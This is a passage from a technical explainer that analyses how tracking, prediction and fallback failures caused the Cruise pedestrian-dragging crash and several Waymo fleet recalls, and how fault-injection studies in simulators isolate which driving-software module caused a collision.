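Exponent allowed a human driver 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and a further 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. These add up to at least 3.1 seconds, but only 2.9 seconds passed between the Nissan's impact and the taxi's. Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too.

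That conclusion is weaker than the times suggest, because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. The taxi travelled about 23 metres in those 2.9 seconds. A driver doing 17.6 mph, the taxi's speed when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, would have covered 15.7 metres during a two-second reaction and about 4.5 metres while braking, stopping roughly 3 metres short of her. A driver who took three seconds to react would have hit her before braking. On these figures, anyone who reacted within about 2.4 seconds could have avoided her. But the driver would also have had to see the Nissan hit her, despite possible glare and the pillar beside the windscreen, and brake for a collision in another lane. Exponent expects only some drivers to do that, so many would still have hit her.

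It is harder to accept Exponent's statement that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. By Exponent's own calculation, the taxi could have waited two seconds after that impact before braking and still avoided the collision.

### From a side impact to a pull-over

After a collision, a separate part of Cruise's software determined what the car did next. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with NHTSA, calls it the collision detection subsystem. In many cases the subsystem made the car pull over out of traffic, and in others it kept the car where it was. The response depended on who or what else was involved, where on the car the impact occurred, and how severe it seemed.

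The subsystem sorted objects into only two classes. It put motor vehicles and other large objects in one, and treated everything else as a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. The unstable label, which had been so important in Tempe, therefore did not affect the pull-over.

To find where the impact had occurred, the subsystem used the object's tracked position just before contact. The pedestrian was low and close to the front of the car, largely out of the lidars' view. They could detect only one leg, bent up and out towards the next lane. As a result, the tracking data did not match her real position, and the subsystem recorded a side impact. If it had recorded a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. The response to a side impact was an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the lane at the edge of the road before it parks.

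The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's outer edge, so the software did not treat the position as a place to stop. The taxi stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off 1.83 seconds after first touching the pedestrian and reached 7.7 mph with her underneath.

Exponent names the misread impact as the root cause of this movement and the map error as a contributing factor. With a correct map, the taxi would apparently have stayed where it was, so on Exponent's account the misreading was not strictly a single point of failure on this street. In any other lane, the misreading alone would have made the car drive off with a person trapped beneath it.

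### A fallback that relied on the failed tracker

The car pulled over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. Koopman warns that, despite the name, such a stop need not carry the least possible risk. The pull-over was a fallback, a planned response for when normal driving has gone wrong. To choose it, the software needed the pedestrian's position, which it got from the tracking that had already failed before the impact. The tracking error therefore also affected the fallback that was meant to protect against it.

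This dependence is more dangerous than the tracker's usual accuracy suggests, because a car is more likely to hit objects that it has tracked badly. Suppose a tracker misplaces 1 object in 1,000, and the car hits 1 in 1,000 of the misplaced objects but only 1 in a million of the others. Out of a million objects, the 1,000 misplaced ones lead to one collision, and the other 999,000 also lead to about one. The tracker's positions are then right 99.9% of the time in ordinary traffic, but only about half the time just after a collision, when the fallback needs them. A test on ordinary driving data would not reveal the lower figure.

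In an earlier Cruise crash, a safety feature acted on a wrong prediction. In June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic when another car approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise told NHTSA that its software predicted the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. In a companion filing, Cruise said that a safety feature, the "reflexive planner", then braked hard to avoid a severe frontal collision.

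The oncoming car did not turn. It hit the Cruise car, which had stopped in the middle of the intersection, and people in both cars were injured, according to *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum article by former NHTSA safety adviser Missy Cummings. Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. The reflexive planner could protect the car from a bad plan, but it used the prediction itself, so it could not protect the car when the prediction was wrong.

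### The evidence that the car did not use

Other data from the taxi indicated that the impact was not a glancing blow to its side. The anti-lock brakes activated 0.23 seconds after first contact, when the left front wheel ran over the pedestrian. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the taxi's final stop. The perception software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car but did not classify or track them.

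None of this changed the manoeuvre. The subsystem used tracked objects to judge where the impact occurred, so legs that were visible in a camera image but had no track did not affect its judgement. Exponent describes no later step in which the software checked its first judgement against new evidence, although the redacted passages may describe one.

A check for mechanical trouble eventually stopped the car. The pedestrian's body resisted its movement, and traction control came on 3.8 seconds after the impact. The left rear wheel had also turned by a different amount from the other wheels. At 5.8 seconds, this mismatch put the car into a "degraded state", Cruise's term for driving with a malfunction, and the car came to rest 3 seconds later. It still had not recognised that a person was underneath. Quinn Emanuel's interviews suggest that the car could otherwise have kept pulling over for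 up to 100 feet.

The wheel sensors provided accidental redundancy. They could detect a problem without data on the pedestrian's location, so the tracking error did not affect them. But Cruise had designed the check to find faults in the car, so it triggered a stop only after the car had dragged the pedestrian for about 4 seconds.

Cruise's remote-assistance staff in Arizona were another possible check. They connected to the taxi within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing bumps. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for their guidance before moving.

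A short wait would have given remote assistance staff a chance to prevent the dragging, but only if they judged the scene correctly. According to Cruise's notes, they had characterised the accident as a "minor collision". Exponent is more confident that an alert driver in the car would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### The articulated bus

Six months earlier, on 23 March 2023, another Cruise car had run into the back of an articulated bus because its software relied on a section of the bus it could no longer detect. The bus, which had two sections connected by a flexible joint, had pulled out from a stop in front of the car. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) says the software detected both sections at first. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one, and the bus then slowed down. The software inferred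 that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to a statement by Cruise's chief executive in Claims Journal (2023).

Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls* explains that the car reacted to the predicted movement of the front of the bus instead of the actual movement of its rear. Cummings gives a different account in IEEE Spectrum, writing that the model estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected lidar data that had detected it correctly. Cruise's filing does not mention rejected lidar data, and it says the software had detected that the bus had two sections. The filing is the better source for the cause, since it comes from the company that examined the logs. In both accounts, the car relied on a prediction despite having correct data about the rear of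 the bus, which it then hit.

In Tempe, Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, and a simple rule to keep them would have helped. The bus crash shows that keeping old information can also cause a collision. Cruise's software kept its estimate of a hidden object for too long and gave it more weight than the visible one. Then in October, it lost track of a pedestrian who was still only a few metres away. A tracker has to keep estimates of objects that pass out of sight but drop them when new measurements contradict them, and no fixed time limit would suit both the bus and the pedestrian.

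An independent check on the distance to the nearest surface ahead might have helped with the bus, because it would not depend on a model of how the bus bends. But it would cause false alarms, since a car that brakes for every nearby surface will brake for vehicles that are about to move out of its way.

### What the remedies cost

Cruise updated its software within two days of the bus crash and said that the same situation would not cause another collision. It had introduced the fault about ten weeks before the crash, in a release on 12 January. Cruise didn't explain in the filing what the update changed. If the new version gives more weight to the visible rear of a bus, it will probably brake earlier and more often behind buses that are only turning or bending.

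After the October collision, Cruise recalled the collision detection subsystem in 950 cars. The company said that with its new software the taxi would have remained stationary, but it did not publish the new rule. The simplest rule would keep the car still after any contact that might involve a person. The car could then stop in a live lane because a plastic bin had bumped its door. Traffic behind might hit it, and it might block an ambulance.

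Cruise's cars had already drawn criticism for blocking streets and obstructing emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have encouraged the decision to move quickly after a collision. In August 2024, NHTSA (2024) closed a separate investigation into Cruise cars that braked too hard or became immobilised. The agency listed 7,632 reports, not counting the immobilised cars. These included ten crashes, four of which caused injuries.

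The choice between staying and moving can be written as a simple comparison. Let C be the expected harm from standing in the lane, D the harm from driving off with a person under the car, and p the probability that someone is there. Staying is better whenever

p × D > C, or p > C ÷ D.

If driving off with a person underneath is 1,000 times as harmful as stopping in the lane, the car should stay put unless it can reliably estimate the chance that someone is underneath at less than 1 in 1,000. A car that has just hit a small object and lost track of it can't reliably make that estimate. After a light scrape from another vehicle on a fast road, pulling over makes sense because there is almost no chance that someone is underneath, and staying in the lane could do a lot of harm. Cruise was right to make the car's response depend on the type of collision, but the car needed stronger evidence before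 moving.

Waiting for remote assistance would cause a shorter delay than a permanent stop, provided that the connection works, but Cummings describes a traffic jam that formed when 20 Cruise cars lost contact with the operations centre. The software could also treat a pedestrian who vanishes from its tracking as still nearby, which would help both before and after a collision. But people often disappear behind parked vans, and a car that stopped for each of them would make little progress in a city. A rule that applied only when someone vanished just after a collision would rarely be triggered, so it would cause little delay.

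The day after the collision, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix to help the cars detect pedestrians underneath them or outside their immediate surroundings. Quinn Emanuel reports that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the accident an "edge case", and that he and the chief operating officer decided against a shutdown. Later that month, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise paused its driverless operations.

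Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of the subsystem once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles when the San Francisco collision happened. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was about 5% to 39%. A fleet that drove 500 million miles a year with the same software could average 5 to 50 of them annually.

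## Waymo's recalls, 2024 to 2026: one error shared by a whole fleet

On 11 December 2023, ten weeks after the Cruise collision, a driverless taxi in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a pickup truck that was being towed. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another driverless taxi hit the same pickup. Both taxis belonged to Waymo, a driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. They were empty, the damage was minor and nobody was hurt.

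Waymo's cars receive the same software releases, so an error in one car's prediction module is usually present in all of them. A common-cause failure can therefore affect a whole fleet as well as the parts of a single car.

### The pickup that did not follow its tow truck

Waymo described the scene in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). The tow truck was driving straight along a center turn lane, pulling the pickup backwards. The pickup stuck out into the travel lane on the right, where the Waymo cars were approaching from behind. The wheels on its rearmost axle, presumably its front wheels since it was facing backwards, were turned. They kept steering the pickup to one side, so it stayed at an angle to the tow truck.

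Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) blames a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. Waymo did not publish the path that the software predicted, but it is easy to see how the angle could mislead a prediction module. Vehicles normally travel in the direction in which they are lined up. Suppose the pickup was moving at 10 metres per second and lay at 15 degrees to the road. If it had travelled along its own axis, it would have moved sideways at

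10 × sin 15° ≈ 2.6 metres per second

and shifted by almost 4 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in a second and a half. A planner that received this prediction could expect the lane to clear. It could expect the same if the prediction module assumed that a towed vehicle soon straightens out behind the one pulling it. The pickup's recent positions would have contradicted both predictions, as the pedestrian's would have in Tempe, but Waymo has not explained how much weight its software gave them.

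The recall covered all 444 cars that could drive without a human and ran software older than the 20 December 2023 release. Waymo told NHTSA that meeting vehicles in such an arrangement was "exceptionally rare". That may be true of an average mile of road, but each Waymo car that caught up with this tow truck met the same arrangement, because the truck carried it along.

### Why shared errors come in clusters

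Suppose ten human drivers pass the same confusing road closure, and each independently has a 1% chance of misreading it and driving into the closed road. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and the chance that all ten do is practically zero.

If ten cars instead run identical software that misreads 1% of closures, always the same ones, all ten pass safely at 99 closures out of 100 and all ten drive into the other one. The average is 0.1 errors per closure in both cases. Sharing software therefore concentrates errors in the same places, and often on the same day, without by itself causing more of them.

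Real cars fall between these extremes, because traffic, light and position differ a little each time. But once one car has failed, the chance that the next will fail in the same place is far higher than the average error rate. The first failure is therefore a useful warning if the company notices it and acts before the next car arrives, though in Phoenix Waymo had only a few minutes to do so.

The number of cars that share an error has also grown. The June 2026 recall was the fleet's sixth, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and Waymo filed two more in November. Six of the eight show how the defects varied:

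| Filed | Recall | Cars | Defect | Module that Waymo named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 24E-013 | 444 | Wrong prediction of a towed vehicle's motion | Prediction |
| December 2025 | 25E084 | 3,067 | Driving on before a stopped school bus had finished | Prediction, acting through a rule about blocking other vehicles |
| May 2026 | 26E026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | None |
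| June 2026 | 26E035 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones at speed | None by name, but Waymo described errors of recognition and of priority |
| November 2026 | 26E086 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes and continuing in them | Unknown |
| November 2026 | 26E087 | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for an officer directing traffic | Unknown |

Waymo's cars share maps as well as software. Waymo's remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, from 2024, was a new software release and a corrected map. A mistake in a map, like one in a module, can mislead every car that uses it.

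### School buses

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the lights stop flashing and the arm folds back. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars sometimes stopped for a bus but drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to two parts of its software, neither of which had caused the problem alone.

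An old and sensible rule barred Waymo's cars from holding up "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 added a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo car as blocking a school bus or another priority vehicle. It then applied the old rule and moved the car out of the way.

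As in Lawrence's example of the road surface and the cyclists, the rule had worked acceptably until Waymo changed the module upstream of it.

Waymo made its repair downstream of the prediction module. The new software puts staying stopped for a school bus ahead of getting out of another vehicle's way. This is a form of recovery, because the car should now stay stopped even when the module wrongly indicates that the car is in the way.

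The dates suggest that a gradual release did not expose the fault. Waymo did not deploy the August release broadly until mid-September, and the first known event followed on 22 September. A small trial can miss a rare fault. Suppose a fault appears on average once in every 3,000 days of driving by one car. A fleet of 3,000 cars would encounter it about once a day, but a trial of 100 cars would encounter it only about once a month. A four-week trial would therefore have a 39% chance (e^(−28/30)) of missing it.

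Waymo told NHTSA that its engineers found the behaviour in October while examining why cars were passing school buses more often. It installed the repair between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 traffic citations related to the fault but had hit nobody.

### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on.

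It is unknown which module was responsible. The software detected the water at least in part, but it may have underestimated the depth, or the planner may have had no rule requiring a full stop for "potentially untraversable" water on a faster road. These faults would need different repairs. In an uncertain case, a planner could stop the car while it gathered more information or waited for help, but stopping on a fast road creates a risk from traffic behind.

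The recall covered both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, so running two versions did not protect the fleet from this defect.

### Two ways into a closed freeway lane

Waymo cars began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of them drove past a ramp closure sign in Phoenix and into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered freeway lanes under construction. All thirteen entries happened on three days, as one would expect of cars that run the same software and encounter the same closures.

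In another incident that May, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding through San Francisco in a Waymo when it drove through a construction zone and police chased it. Slade told CBS News that there were signs and lights, and that the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Failing to recognise a zone is ordinarily an error of perception, and ranking hazards is ordinarily part of planning, though the filing uses neither term.

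A simplified planner makes the difference clear. Let p be the probability that the software assigns to a lane being closed, and Z the harm it expects from entering a closed lane. Let q be the probability of some other hazard in the car's present lane, such as a vehicle about to cut in, and H the harm from staying there if the hazard is real. A planner that minimises expected harm will move into the closed lane when

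q × H > p × Z

Suppose Z is 100, q is 0.2 and H is 100, so the hazard counts for 20. If the software recognises the closure and sets p at 0.9, entering counts for 90 and the car stays where it is. If it misreads the cones and sets p at 0.1, entering counts for only 10 and the car moves over. The planner works correctly in both cases, but in the second it is using a wrong value of p.

The car can also enter the closed lane when it recognizes the cones perfectly. If p is 1, entering the lane counts for 100. But if the software assigns the other hazard a harm of 600 instead of 100, that hazard counts for 120, and the car drives between the cones. A better cone detector would not help, because the software already recognizes the cones correctly. These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published its actual rule.

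The April entries seem to be failures of recognition, since Waymo said that those cars did not recognise the closure signs. For the seven cars in May, Waymo's filing lists misrecognition "and/or" wrong priorities, without a count for each. The distinction matters because even a perfect repair of recognition would not prevent entries caused by wrong priorities.

Waymo's update improved the recognition of construction zones and raised their priority over other freeway hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may already be in one. Slowing down offers some protection if either of the other changes fails, but the car must still recognise the zone eventually.

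### An officer hidden by traffic

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car collided with another vehicle at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies, a car-news site, gives the fullest account of the recall that followed, 26E087. The Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer, the intersection appeared clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, confirms that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of him.

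Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces what is probably Waymo's earlier report of the same crash, with the exact day blacked out. It places the collision in Austin, Texas, at 10:01 a.m. The Waymo stopped, waited for cross traffic to clear and entered the intersection. An officer had directed a passenger car through from the side. The Waymo slowed to give way, but the cars collided, and both were towed. Waymo reported no injuries. If this is the same crash, the early report left out the most important fact, that the officer had told the Waymo to stop and then disappeared from its view.

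In Tempe, the software lost a record of where a pedestrian had been. Here the missing information was an officer's order to stop. That order stays in force until the officer gives another one, however long a lorry blocks the view, whereas an estimate of a hidden pedestrian's position becomes less reliable every second because she may have moved.

The traffic that hid the officer was evidence that the order to stop still applied, because officers usually hold one road to let vehicles on the other cross. After that traffic had passed, the officer could still have been sending cars from the side, so the empty space in front of the Waymo did not mean that it could go.

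To fix this, the car could store "stopped by an officer" as a state that ends only when an officer waves it on. But the officer might leave while a bus blocks the car's view, and the car would then wait indefinitely. A designer could let the state expire after, say, 30 seconds without any sign of an officer, and have the car ask for human help before it moves. If passing traffic usually hides an officer for less than 30 seconds, this rule would prevent most such errors with few drawbacks.

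Published accounts of the recall don't identify the faulty module. The camera software may have stopped detecting the officer, a tracker may have deleted him too soon, or the planner may have treated "no officer visible" as "no officer present". Waymo updated the last cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times.

### Whether the repairs held

When its cars handle a situation badly, Waymo can keep them away from it or change the software. Keeping them away is faster and does not require understanding the fault. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo restricted driving the same day at times and places where fast roads were more likely to be flooded. These limits still depend on weather data and maps to identify the risky roads. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the April limits apparently did not keep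 every car out of the water.

The freeway repairs have been less successful. After the Phoenix events in April, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars respond to closures. The seven Bay Area entries came a month later. Waymo stopped its freeway service on 19 May and began installing new software on 16 June. It started to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

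Waymo's cars then entered closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's filing for recall 26E086 lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three probably involved the cars that drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another Waymo briefly drove on the hard shoulder, trying to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

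On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures after May. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets. It has continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News. On 30 November, Rivers reported the company still had no software remedy.

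The thirteen spring entries fell within 38 days and the eleven autumn incidents within 40. These similar rates are unreliable evidence that the summer update achieved little, because the number of closed lanes the cars passed safely is unknown. The fleet was about 16% larger by November, and Waymo had added freeway service in Miami and Austin. The autumn count may also include closures other than construction zones. If the cars passed twice as many closures in the autumn, the update could have cut the error rate by more than half and still left eleven incidents.

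In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the previous year's school-bus repair had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the repair date. This shows that the cars still passed stopped school buses, but not that the repair had no effect. The faulty software was in broad use for about two months, and the repaired software had been in use for about a year. Suppose there were 12 incidents in the two months before the repair and 18 in the twelve months after it. Most would have come after the repair, even though the monthly number fell from 6 to 1.5.

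Waymo's own filing is also consistent with other causes. In it, Waymo linked 12 citations to the interaction between predictions and the rule about priority vehicles, and mentioned that the same update contained other improvements around school buses. A repair can remove one cause completely while cars continue to pass buses for another reason. NHTSA opened its original investigation after a media report of a Waymo that approached a stopped bus from a side street and passed in front of it, which may not have involved the priority-vehicle rule.

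Phil Koopman, who wrote the critical analysis of the Cruise crash, is less forgiving. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he argues that the repeated failures cast doubt on how Waymo validates its fast repairs. He also asks whether the failures are a side effect of moving to end-to-end machine learning, which the filings do not settle. The filings do show that Waymo changed the cars' behaviour quickly several times, and that similar behaviour returned within months in two of those cases.

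### Remote staff as a shared dependency

A Waymo car that meets a confusing situation can send a question to a human in the company's "fleet response" team. Waymo (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. The remote worker provides information, but the software remains in control of the car and does not rely on the answer alone. This gives a single car a way to recover, but all the cars share the same staff, so it works only if they do not all need help at once.

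In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars asked for remote confirmation at the same time. Waymo later told the state's utilities regulator, the CPUC, that its cars had 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area during the peak of the outage. The regulator defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff retrieved the remaining cars by hand. Some stops were unrelated to crossing intersections. Waymo suspended its taxi service and tried to park its cars or return them to the depot.

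A simple calculation shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, 50 remote workers each need one minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 50 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car drives for 100 minutes between requests. The workers therefore receive about 10 requests a minute, and about 10 cars are stationary at any moment while someone helps them.

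Then the traffic lights fail, and each car needs help after only 5 minutes of driving. The staff can still answer 50 requests a minute, so the 1,000 cars get through one round of requests in

1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 minutes.

Each car drives for 5 of those minutes and waits for the other 15, so about 750 cars are standing still at any moment. A moving car sends requests 20 times as often as before, but the number of stationary cars has risen 75-fold, even though every remote worker is doing the job properly.

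The stationary cars can also block streets that the fire brigade or repair crews need. Waymo could hire more staff, but a team large enough for a city-wide power cut would have little to do on most days. Waymo could instead let the software handle more cases without confirmation. That would keep cars from queuing for a response from staff, but remove the human check at the intersections where the software is least certain.

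Some of Waymo's repairs increase its dependence on remote staff. The June 2026 remedy for construction zones included more scope for remote assistance when a car enters one. This makes sense when only one car needs help, but several cars may enter the same closure and call the same team. Remote assistance works best as a backup for faults that affect one car at a time, and shared software tends to produce faults that affect many cars at once.

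### One update for every car, and the crash rate

Sharing software also has a large advantage, because one correction can reach every car. Waymo began installing its repair for pickups towed backwards nine days after the Phoenix collisions and finished within 32 days. A human driver who learns from hitting a towed truck does not make other drivers better. Some repairs take longer, however. Waymo finished its repair for hidden traffic officers about six months after the 8 May crash, and each car remained exposed to the fault until it received the new software.

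The strongest evidence in Waymo's favour is its crash rate. Rivers reports the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance. If the figure is right, it outweighs much of what the recalls reveal, because a new fault could double Waymo's rate of serious crashes and still leave it at a tenth of the human rate.

The claim comes from Waymo, and its value depends on the benchmark. Human drivers often don't report small collisions, so a comparison of serious crashes is more trustworthy than one of all crashes. The roads and conditions also have to match. When Waymo keeps its cars off flooded streets and freeways, it avoids some difficult driving, so a fair benchmark must exclude human driving there.

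The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* cites the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year, but the company had put more cars on the road. A falling rate does not show how Waymo compares with human drivers, and it is an average over many software releases. If a faulty release doubled the crash rate for two months out of 24, the average for the whole period would rise by only about 8%.

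Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that causes no collision. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the eleven closed-lane incidents of the autumn, so none of them adds to its crash rate. Eleven incidents are too few to show that driving into a closed lane is safe. Even if each had a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them did (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). This calculation also assumes that the incidents are independent, which is not true of cars with the same software entering the same closure.

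## Experiments that insert errors into driving software

It is often unclear from Waymo's filings which module failed, and the NTSB gave two different explanations for the wrong label in Tempe. Engineers can repeat a crash in a simulator with one module corrected, which investigators can't do with a real crash. Engineers can also deliberately insert an error into one module to see how the rest of the system responds, which is called fault injection.

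An engineer first records a simulated drive in which nothing goes wrong. She then alters one module's output, for example by moving every detected car half a metre to the left, and runs the other modules unchanged on the altered data. If the self-driving car now crashes, the inserted error caused the crash, provided that the simulator always gives the same result when it repeats the same drive.

Fault injection also shows how often an error does no harm, because a simulation counts safe drives as well as crashes. Crash reports leave out the safe drives, so investigators who find a half-metre position error in 50 crashes can't tell from the reports how dangerous it is. The error is very dangerous if it occurred on 60 drives in total, but almost harmless if it occurred on a million.

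Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* that studies of attacks on car sensors rarely establish whether the attacks make the car do anything dangerous.

### Random noise in three modules

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, tested Pylot, an open-source driving system with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Pylot drove in CARLA, a simulator that supplies the roads, traffic and weather. In a preliminary experiment, they took 100 drives that had gone normally and added random noise to one module's output at a time. They resized or shifted the boxes that perception had drawn around objects, or moved the points on predicted or planned paths. They did this three times, and on average the following shares of drives failed:

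| Module | Limits on the noise | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 10%, 20%, 50% | 3% | 4% | 19% |
| Prediction | 0.1 m, 0.5 m, 1 m | 1% | 17% | 45% |
| Planning | 0.1 m, 0.2 m, 0.5 m | 3% | 15% | 31% |

(The paper prints 6% for medium perception noise, but its three results of 3%, 1% and 9% average 4%.)

Most drives succeeded, even with large noise. The table can't be used to rank the modules, because a 50% change to a box and a one-metre shift in a path are not comparable. But half a metre of noise in planning caused nearly twice as many failures as the same amount in prediction. This is probably because an error in the planned path moves the car, whereas an error in another vehicle's predicted path matters only if that vehicle is close enough to affect the plan.

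The simple recovery formula assumes a fixed probability that something catches an error. In Pylot, the share of drives that survived noise in prediction fell from 99% to 83% to 55% as the noise grew, so a probability measured on small errors would be far too high for large ones. A drive can also survive without anything catching the error. On some drives, a later module may have compensated for it, but on others the affected vehicle was probably too far away to matter. A car that survives only because the road is empty would have no protection from the same error in traffic.

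### Collisions caused by a single module

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues searched for traffic and weather conditions in which Pylot's own modules made errors, without altering any module's output. They kept the collisions in which only one chosen module had erred. For this they needed a separate measure of error for each module that excluded errors received from upstream.

For perception, they measured how much each detected box overlapped with the object's true box in the simulator, giving nearby objects more weight. For prediction, they compared the predicted path with the vehicle's actual path, after shifting the actual path by perception's current position error. If the detector places a van one metre too far left, and the predicted path is also one metre too far left throughout, the prediction error is zero because the whole offset came from perception.

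The planning error was the number of points where the planned path overlapped the predicted position of a detected object. By this measure, a planner that drives into an undetected van has no error. The control error was how far the car's actual position and velocity differed from the plan a moment later.

Each module had an error threshold, and only errors in the last half second before the collision counted. A collision was attributed to the chosen module if only that module exceeded its threshold.

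The search started from four situations: joining a highway, leaving one, and turning left or right at an intersection without signals. A program varied the weather and the routes and speeds of other vehicles, simulated each scene, and gave it a score:

score = (chosen module's error − average error of the other modules) − closest distance to another object

The errors are totals over the last half second. A scene scores highly when the chosen module errs, the others work, and the car nearly hits something. The program reused high-scoring scenes more often and tended to make only small changes to them, while it tended to give low-scoring scenes new routes and weather. Wang and colleagues ran each search for three hours, repeated it three times, and compared the average results with those for randomly generated scenes:

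| Module | Collisions found with random scenes | Collisions found by the search | Collisions avoided after correcting the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 7.7 | 55.3 | 89% |
| Prediction | 23.3 | 75.3 | 89% |
| Planning | 34.0 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Control | 4.6 | 14.3 | 100% |

In one case, a perception error placed the surrounding cars too far to the left while Pylot was turning left. Pylot treated the gap as safe and kept accelerating into a collision. In another case, the prediction module predicted that a car on the right would stay in its lane, but the car cut in.

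Control rarely failed, partly because Pylot uses a conventional type of controller known to be robust. The search also couldn't produce the sudden changes in load that engineers normally use to test such controllers, so the low number of failures may overstate how robust it is.

To check the diagnoses, Wang and colleagues repeated each collision but replaced the chosen module's output with a correct one, starting from its first error in the last half second. The last column shows how many of the collisions then disappeared. About nine in ten of the perception and prediction collisions did, which is good evidence that those modules had caused them. The 100% for planning and control is much weaker evidence. There is no single correct plan, so they substituted immediate braking, which could also prevent a collision that another module had caused.

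The half-second window suits sudden errors better than slow ones. In the last half second before the Tempe crash, Uber's software correctly predicted that the woman was in the car's path. Her label was still wrong, but this method measures only the position and size of the boxes. It would probably have found no error in perception or prediction and left planning as the suspected cause, although the software had started changing her label about five seconds earlier.

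Collisions with a single faulty module also seem to be in the minority. Before building their own search, Wang and colleagues tried two existing programs that look for collisions of any kind. The programs found 363 collisions, of which 126 (35%) counted as having a single faulty module. In most of the others, several modules were faulty.

However, the 35% depends on the thresholds for counting a module as wrong. The prediction module counted as wrong once its error reached roughly 10 centimetres, although noise of that size made only about 1% of drives fail in the preliminary experiment. A collision caused by perception alone would therefore be excluded if prediction also had a harmless 11-centimetre error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that correcting one module might have prevented some of the excluded collisions, so the share with a single decisive error may be well above 35%.

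### Half a metre beside the lane and half a metre at its edge

Engineers usually test a detector on its own, measuring how many objects it finds and how far off its positions are, then averaging the results over many labelled scenes. These averages can hide the errors that matter most, because an error about an object in the car's path may count no more than the same error about an object in a car park.

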